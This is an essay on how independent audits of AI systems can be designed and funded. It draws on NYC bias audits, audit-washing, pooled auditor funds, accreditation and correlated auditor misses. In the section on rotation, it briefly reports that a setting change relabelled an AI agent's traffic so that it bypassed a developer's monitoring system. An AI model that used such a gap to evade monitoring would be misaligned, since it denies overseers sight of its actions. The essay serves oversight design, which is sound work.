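Since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed a yearly independent bias audit of any automated tool that plays a large enough part in hiring or promotion. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40/50, or 0.8. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

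For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. Only 18 (about 5%) had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it largely let employers decide whether their own tools were covered. An employer without a published audit might have no such tool, have decided that its tool didn't count, or be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

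Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which may also reflect employers' discretion over publication. Suppose 200 employers audit their tools and half the tools fall below 0.8. If only 18 employers publish their audits, 16 with good results and two with bad ones, 89% of the published audits will show ratios of 0.8 or higher. This would mislead the public even if every auditor had done honest work.

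Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*, also from 2024, and concluded that the city had not established an effective auditing regime. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of the tools covered, and auditors had trouble getting data. People disagreed so widely about what made an auditor legitimate that Groves and colleagues identified four roles that auditors played. Auditors, software vendors and employers worked out the law's meaning among themselves, in ways that failed to protect applicants. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem was, but the students' count makes the overall conclusion believable.

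Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned of such results in 2022, in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. They say "audit-washing" occurs when an inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, gives false assurance that a company is following laws or norms. The company gets credit for accountability while a harmful or illegal practice continues. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how much they do for the environment. To prevent audit-washing, Goodman and Trehu want the rules to specify who does the audit, what it covers, why it is needed and how the auditor should measure success.

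Audit-washing can happen even when the auditor is honest. A developer could keep its promise under the White House Accord by hiring a competent firm to check one minor control, and then advertise that it had passed an independent audit. The firm's report might be fully accurate and state its narrow scope plainly, but few customers would read that statement.

Illinois has largely avoided New York's problem with scope, since a developer can't easily pretend that its revenue is below $500 million. It has done less to settle who is qualified to audit. California's list of designated IVOs may come too late to help, because California has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify, and the Illinois audit requirement begins that same day.

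## Who should choose, pay and check the auditors?

A developer can influence an auditor through the fees it pays, invitations to future audits, the records it hands over, its power to redact and the prospect of a job. No single reform deals with all of these. For example, a common fund for paying auditors would stop a developer from cutting off a critic's income, but the developer could still deny the critic access to its logs. Every remedy also has drawbacks, usually that it takes up experts' time, slows the audit or reveals confidential information.

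### Disclosure, cooling-off and rotation

Disclosure is the easiest remedy but changes the least, because the auditor still receives the income it discloses. It works better if someone other than the developer chooses the auditor and can reject one with a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, so that critics would at least not have to search staff pages for conflicts.

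Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. A wait before joining an auditor stops people from judging work they recently did themselves, and a wait before leaving for a developer gives them less reason to use an audit to impress a future employer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that the second wait could also cover the developer's competitors. That would protect trade secrets, but there are so few frontier developers that it would close off most of the best-paid jobs in the field, and auditors might struggle to recruit. An auditor could pay departing staff during the wait if it could afford to.

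Rotation makes evaluators less familiar with a company's staff, but also with its systems. During its first embedded assessment at Anthropic, METR found that changing one setting relabelled an AI agent's traffic and made it bypass the monitoring system entirely. METR said some of the weaknesses it found would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. Evaluators who moved on every few months would probably find fewer of them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests a cheaper substitute: having colleagues who don't work inside the developer periodically review the embedded team's findings. That seems better for small auditors, though it won't help much if the colleagues share the team's outlook.

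### How a pooled fund would work

In *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that participating developers pay into one fund run by an independent body, so that no developer pays its own evaluators. They would begin with a contract, because developers could sign one without waiting for a new law. They admit that a contract "binds least when it matters most", since a developer facing an unwelcome finding could withdraw.

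Meta has tried a partial solution with its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years. It can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes, but the board will eventually close if Meta stops adding to the trust.

Kalkar and colleagues would make contributions compulsory. Their fund would work as follows:

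1. A law requires companies to pay in advance and allows the fund to pursue those that don't.
2. A fund administrator charges each company according to the work it is likely to create, which depends on how many families of models it has, how much they change and how hard they are to assess. A publicly accountable body approves the fees and the budget, and an outside accountant checks the fund's books every year.
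3. The administrator divides the money among five accounts, described below.
4. Auditors bid for each job by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they will need. A committee rejects bids that lack the necessary expertise, staff or security, and only then compares prices.
5. The administrator pays in stages, such as when the auditor finishes collecting data, delivers evidence that others can inspect, and submits its report. The fee doesn't depend on the verdict, and auditors earn no bonus for finding more faults.

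The account for ordinary audits would presumably be the largest. A protected reserve would pay for repeat audits, retests and investigations of incidents, and neither the companies nor the original auditor could veto its use. The other three accounts would cover training and shared methods, public reports on findings across many audits, and the cost of running the system.

Suppose the fund raises $100 million a year, including $30 million from one developer. Three auditors bid $5 million, $4 million and $1.5 million to assess that developer's new model. The committee rejects the lowest bid because that auditor has nowhere secure to keep the records. It chooses the $5 million bid over the $4 million one because the plan includes an important test that the other lacks. The developer owes $30 million regardless of which auditor is chosen or what it reports.

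If a staged payment is due only when the auditor has finished collecting data, a developer could delay the auditor's fee by delaying the data. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be an acceptable audit result. The fund should therefore treat a developer's documented refusal to provide data as the end of data collection and pay the auditor.

A fund could also come to depend on its largest contributor. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a rule that could help, though they wrote it for a body that would judge developers' public statements about who can stop a dangerous project. No contributor could supply more than 20% of that body's money, and the body would need two years of funding before it published its first judgement. An evaluation fund with the same cap would need at least five contributors, and the developer contributing $30 million in the example would exceed the cap.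 A two-year reserve is easier to arrange and would give the fund time to replace a developer that left in anger.

The fund would end the auditor's dependence on a developer's money, but the auditor would still need the developer to give it access. Suppose the winning auditor asks for six months of monitoring logs and receives two weeks of them. It can complain without risking its income, but it still doesn't know what happened during the rest of that period. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that outside supervisors would still rely on the developer for access and for the expertise to understand what they see, but they hope to make this dependence smaller and more visible.

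A fund should also buy computing for evaluators itself, because a developer can withdraw free credits at any time. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects. They found that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data, funding and model access behind them never had more than partial independence. This follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which includes the ability to continue without a provider's approval, but it still supports having the fund buy computing.

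Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers and businesses that use AI in risky settings. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy's limit, so it has less reason to pay for research into a catastrophe whose damage would far exceed that limit. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

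### Who assigns the auditor?

If a fund paid whichever auditor the developer picked, auditors would still have the main reward for leniency, which is more business. Raji and colleagues cite research finding that car owners were significantly less likely to return to emissions-testing stations that had failed their vehicles. A station could therefore attract customers by being lenient, even if every station charged the same price.

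A regulator could choose the auditor instead, and match the auditor's skills to the risk. British financial regulators already have a similar power. The Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a firm by an outside expert, appoint the expert itself and make the firm pay. But auditors would then want to please the regulator, and a regulator that had publicly praised a developer might prefer a lenient auditor.

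Choosing auditors by lottery would prevent developers from lobbying for the one they prefer. The lottery would have to draw only from auditors qualified for the particular job, since otherwise it could send a biologist to inspect network security. If only two auditors qualified, the developer could predict that one of them would be chosen and try to win favor with both.

Kalkar and colleagues' committee is a compromise between these methods. It would spread work among qualified auditors by rotation or competition. Its members would serve fixed terms and stand aside if they had a conflict of interest. A developer could object to an auditor that had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but could not choose a replacement. The same rule should apply to the individual members of an audit team. OpenAI approves the members of Transluce's team, and an outside committee would achieve much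 less if a developer could still reject the toughest people on the chosen auditor's team.

Assigning an auditor takes longer than letting the developer hire one it already knows, and the developer must show its secrets to people it didn't choose. Kalkar and colleagues would have the body that licenses auditors check the auditors' security, which should answer the most reasonable objections.

### Access and protection from retaliation

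A contract can give an auditor access sooner than a law can, and can describe the developer's systems in more detail. Besides the staff-level access that the AI Evaluator Forum's letter demands, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends a process for requesting more access when evaluators find something unexpected. The developer would have to give reasons for refusing. But a developer that dislikes the terms can decline to renew the contract, so a legal right to access is stronger.

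Kalkar and colleagues would have an arbitration authority with binding powers settle disputes over access. The auditor would explain why it needed a record, the developer could offer an alternative, and the arbitrator would decide whether that was good enough. Without an arbitrator, the two sides could argue until the model was out of date. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. This penalizes developers for secrecy, but auditors have to be careful, because a refusal is not evidence of any particular fault.

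Access also depends on whether good records exist. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside software company to retrieve data from its automated system. When the state's Auditor General asked for data, the agency did not supply credible, complete and timely records, which weakened later audits. A law on access should therefore specify which records developers must keep.

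Unannounced visits would make it harder to tidy up beforehand. A study of 205 English hospitals, cited by Raji and colleagues, found that patients thought the wards were cleaner during inspection periods. Surprise visits are difficult to arrange at an AI developer, which may need to vet visitors and supervise them around sensitive systems. Embedded evaluators have an advantage because they are already on site.

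Auditors also need protection from lawsuits. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, subpoenaed civil society groups that had scrutinised it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes a safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. It also recommends that confidentiality agreements preserve evaluators' right to report serious dangers to the authorities.

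Neither promise stops a developer from quietly ending its relationship with an auditor. The best protection is for someone other than the developer to choose the next auditor.

### Accreditation and random re-checks

A fund or regulator could use accreditation to identify auditors able to do the work. Kalkar and colleagues would accredit each auditor only for particular kinds of work, so an organisation that was good at testing AI classroom tutors would need separate accreditation to assess hacking ability. Individual evaluators would also take proficiency tests, some of them hidden in their ordinary work so that evaluators couldn't make a special effort. The idea of hidden tests comes from forensic laboratories.

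Training can make auditors more consistent. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. They also cite a randomised trial in which training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. The evidence for strict licensing is weaker. Several studies found that changing the licensing requirements for accountants made no meaningful difference to quality, and licensing tends to reduce the number of people available. Raji and colleagues therefore prefer accreditation by a professional body, with some government oversight.

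Accredited auditors can still become careless, so someone has to re-check their work. Kalkar and colleagues would re-check a random selection of audits, along with those that had the most serious consequences or attracted credible complaints. If a report's conclusions lacked support, the auditor would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. Repeated failures would stop its new assignments and could cost it its accreditation. If the checkers picked one audit in five at random, an auditor that softened five reports would have a 67% chance of having at least one of them re-checked:

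1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

American accounting offers some evidence that inspections work. Raji and colleagues cite research in which auditors subject to inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board did better work than auditors, mostly of foreign companies, whom the board was not allowed to inspect. The two groups may have differed in other ways. Another study found that the inspections improved quality partly by driving weaker auditors out of the market. Losing auditors would be a bigger problem in AI because there are so few.

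If audits are re-checked, auditors can't assume that nobody will examine their work. But the checkers need access to the same private evidence, so developers would have to show their secrets to another group. The checkers could also become too lenient. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that every checker needs another checker, and they would require the body at the top to publish its own funding, decisions and mistakes.

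### Government evaluators

Government institutes don't need developers' fees, and they may know things that private auditors don't, especially about weapons. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year at the start of 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, which made it much larger than METR or Apollo Research.

These institutes still mostly need developers' cooperation to see unreleased models. A legislature could make pre-release testing by the institutes compulsory, and they would then depend less on developers than any private auditor does.

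A government body would be more dependent on politicians. A minister who wants AI investment might discourage a damaging report, and one who has promised to be tough on technology companies might encourage one. Even an established watchdog can come close to being abolished, as the US accounting oversight board did in 2025. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body that accredits AI auditors might do better outside government, partly to escape political changes and limits on public salaries. A private body would need protection from the industry that funded it.

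Governments also overlook problems and fail to act. NIST, the US standards agency, tested facial recognition software for years without measuring whether it worked equally well for different groups. It began to do so after an outside audit exposed large differences. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed in 2023. American aviation regulators let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people.

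Cooperation between institutes could spread expertise, but so far it has been uneven. Adan and colleagues found that in three joint testing exercises by the international network of government institutes, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from labelling data to designing tasks on fraud and phishing, but the published records don't show it running a model. A country in that position can contribute good tests without being able to check the results itself.

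Government institutes may work best as one auditor among several, because they face different pressures from private auditors. A nonprofit worried about losing access and an institute worried about displeasing a minister are unlikely to soften the same finding for the same reason.

### How much does a second auditor add?

Suppose two auditors each miss a fault with probability 0.2. If their misses are independent, both will miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If the same things tend to fool them both, the chance is higher. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for this. They apply it to an AI system and an AI auditor that share components, but it works equally well for two human teams:

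P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

Here pA and pB are the two auditors' chances of missing the fault, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together, if the two chances are equal). With a correlation of 0.5, the result is

0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%

The second auditor still helps, because one alone would miss 20% of the faults. But the pair misses three times as many as two independent auditors would.

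Adding more auditors of the same kind hardly helps. Their misses would have a correlation of 0.5, for example, if a shared blind spot hid one fault in nine from all of them, however many there were, and each separately missed a tenth of the rest.

| Number of auditors | Faults all of them miss, if independent | Faults all of them miss, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
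| 3 | 0.8% | 11.2% |
| Very many | Almost none | 11.1% |

A weaker auditor with a different method can add more than a second strong one with the same method. If the first auditor misses 20% of faults and the weaker one independently misses 40%, the pair will miss only 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. The weaker auditor could miss almost 60% and still add more than the strong auditor that shares the first one's blind spot.

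Auditors who borrow each other's tests and learn from the same people will tend to share blind spots. Auditors also use AI to search through large numbers of records, as METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did when they investigated the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. If two auditors use the same model for this, both may miss the same thing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes.

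Working separately doesn't guarantee independence either. In an experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander also cite, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, probably because some inputs are hard for everyone. So two very different auditors would probably miss more than 4% together.

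Shared standards help readers to compare auditors but may lead all of them to use the same tests. Standardising the report while leaving the method open would address this. Brundage and colleagues recommend a common process for audits but would let auditors choose their methods. Every report could state what access the auditor had, what its tests could have detected, how many known faults it missed and which tools or models it shared with other auditors. For important audits, the fund could then require the second auditor to use different tests and reach its conclusions before seeing the first auditor's report.

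Planted faults can help to detect drifting standards, and could also show how often two auditors miss the same faults. Suppose two auditors each miss ten of 50 planted faults. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about two of the same faults. If they both miss six, the correlation is about 0.5, and the fund should pair one of them with a different auditor.

Second audits have drawbacks besides their fees. If two auditors each wrongly flag 10% of safe models, and their errors are independent, at least one of them will flag 19% of safe models. The developer must also give outsiders access to its systems twice, and each audit occupies experts who could be examining something else. It makes sense to reserve second audits for the most dangerous abilities and a random sample of the rest.

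### Too few experts and ageing rules

The most serious practical objection to strict rules is that they might leave nobody to do the audits. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the organisations specialising in frontier AI safety evaluation had only a few hundred full-time staff, and many people with the right skills have ties to a developer.

AI auditors would also find it hard to meet the usual limits on how much of their income comes from one client. In other fields, an auditor's independence often comes into question when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that worked only for five frontier developers, in equal amounts, would get 20% from each. A pooled fund would largely avoid this problem, because the fund would pay the auditor instead of any one developer doing so.

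Brundage and colleagues suggest stricter rules for the people in charge of an audit. A lead auditor should hold no direct shares in the developer. Someone who recently left the developer could still help as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, if the auditor explained and prominently disclosed the exception. This is reasonable, although a lead auditor who doesn't understand the subcontractor's work can't supervise it properly. Training would reduce the need for such exceptions, which is why the fund's account for newcomers matters, but training senior evaluators will take years.

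Rules can also go out of date. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a new model about every two months, much faster than most legislatures can amend a law. But the reasons for not letting a developer choose its own auditor don't change with each model. A law could fix who appoints and pays auditors, what access they get and who settles disputes, and leave the tests to a standards board that can revise them.

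Individual audits also need to expire. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse when the model or its safeguards change significantly, but nobody has yet agreed how big that change should be. If the threshold is too low, auditors will spend their time on minor updates, and if it is too high, companies will be able to advertise audits of systems they no longer run.

### Which combinations work best?

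The remedies work best together because each tends to leave a gap that another can fill. A fund to pay auditors needs to be combined with outside assignment, because developers who still choose their own auditors will choose lenient ones. Assigned auditors need a right of access, or they will have little to examine. Audits also need re-checks, since an auditor with secure funding and full access can still do poor work.

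| Combination | Who could start it | What it would change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, cooling-off periods, safe harbours and a published list of refused requests | Auditors and developers, immediately | Ties and refusals become visible, and lawsuits less likely | The developer still chooses the auditor and controls access; some auditors still need its fees |
| A voluntary fund with outside assignment, access by contract and re-checks | Several developers acting together | A critical report no longer threatens the auditor's fee or its next assignment | Any developer can leave |
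| A compulsory fund with outside assignment, legal access, binding arbitration and re-checks | A legislature | Developers can't escape by leaving | Political pressure, shared blind spots and a shortage of experts |

The compulsory version addresses the most dependencies but requires the most new institutions, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies in their plan don't exist. A voluntary fund would be a useful trial, especially if developers committed several years of funding in advance. In either version, second audits by people who use different methods would do more to reduce shared blind spots than another conflict-of-interest rule.

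There is little evidence for the package as a whole. The Gujarat experiment tested a similar package, but on factories, where engineers could measure pollution directly. Nobody seems to have published a similar test for frontier AI, or an estimate of how often two AI auditors miss the same fault. It is also unclear how many evaluators would leave the field if they faced a long cooling-off period.

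A voluntary fund could answer some of these questions. It could choose the auditor for a random half of its audits, let the developers choose for the rest, and have the same outside team re-check both halves. The re-checks would have to use different methods from the original audits. Otherwise, the experiment might show which auditors wrote harsher reports, but not which missed fewer dangers.
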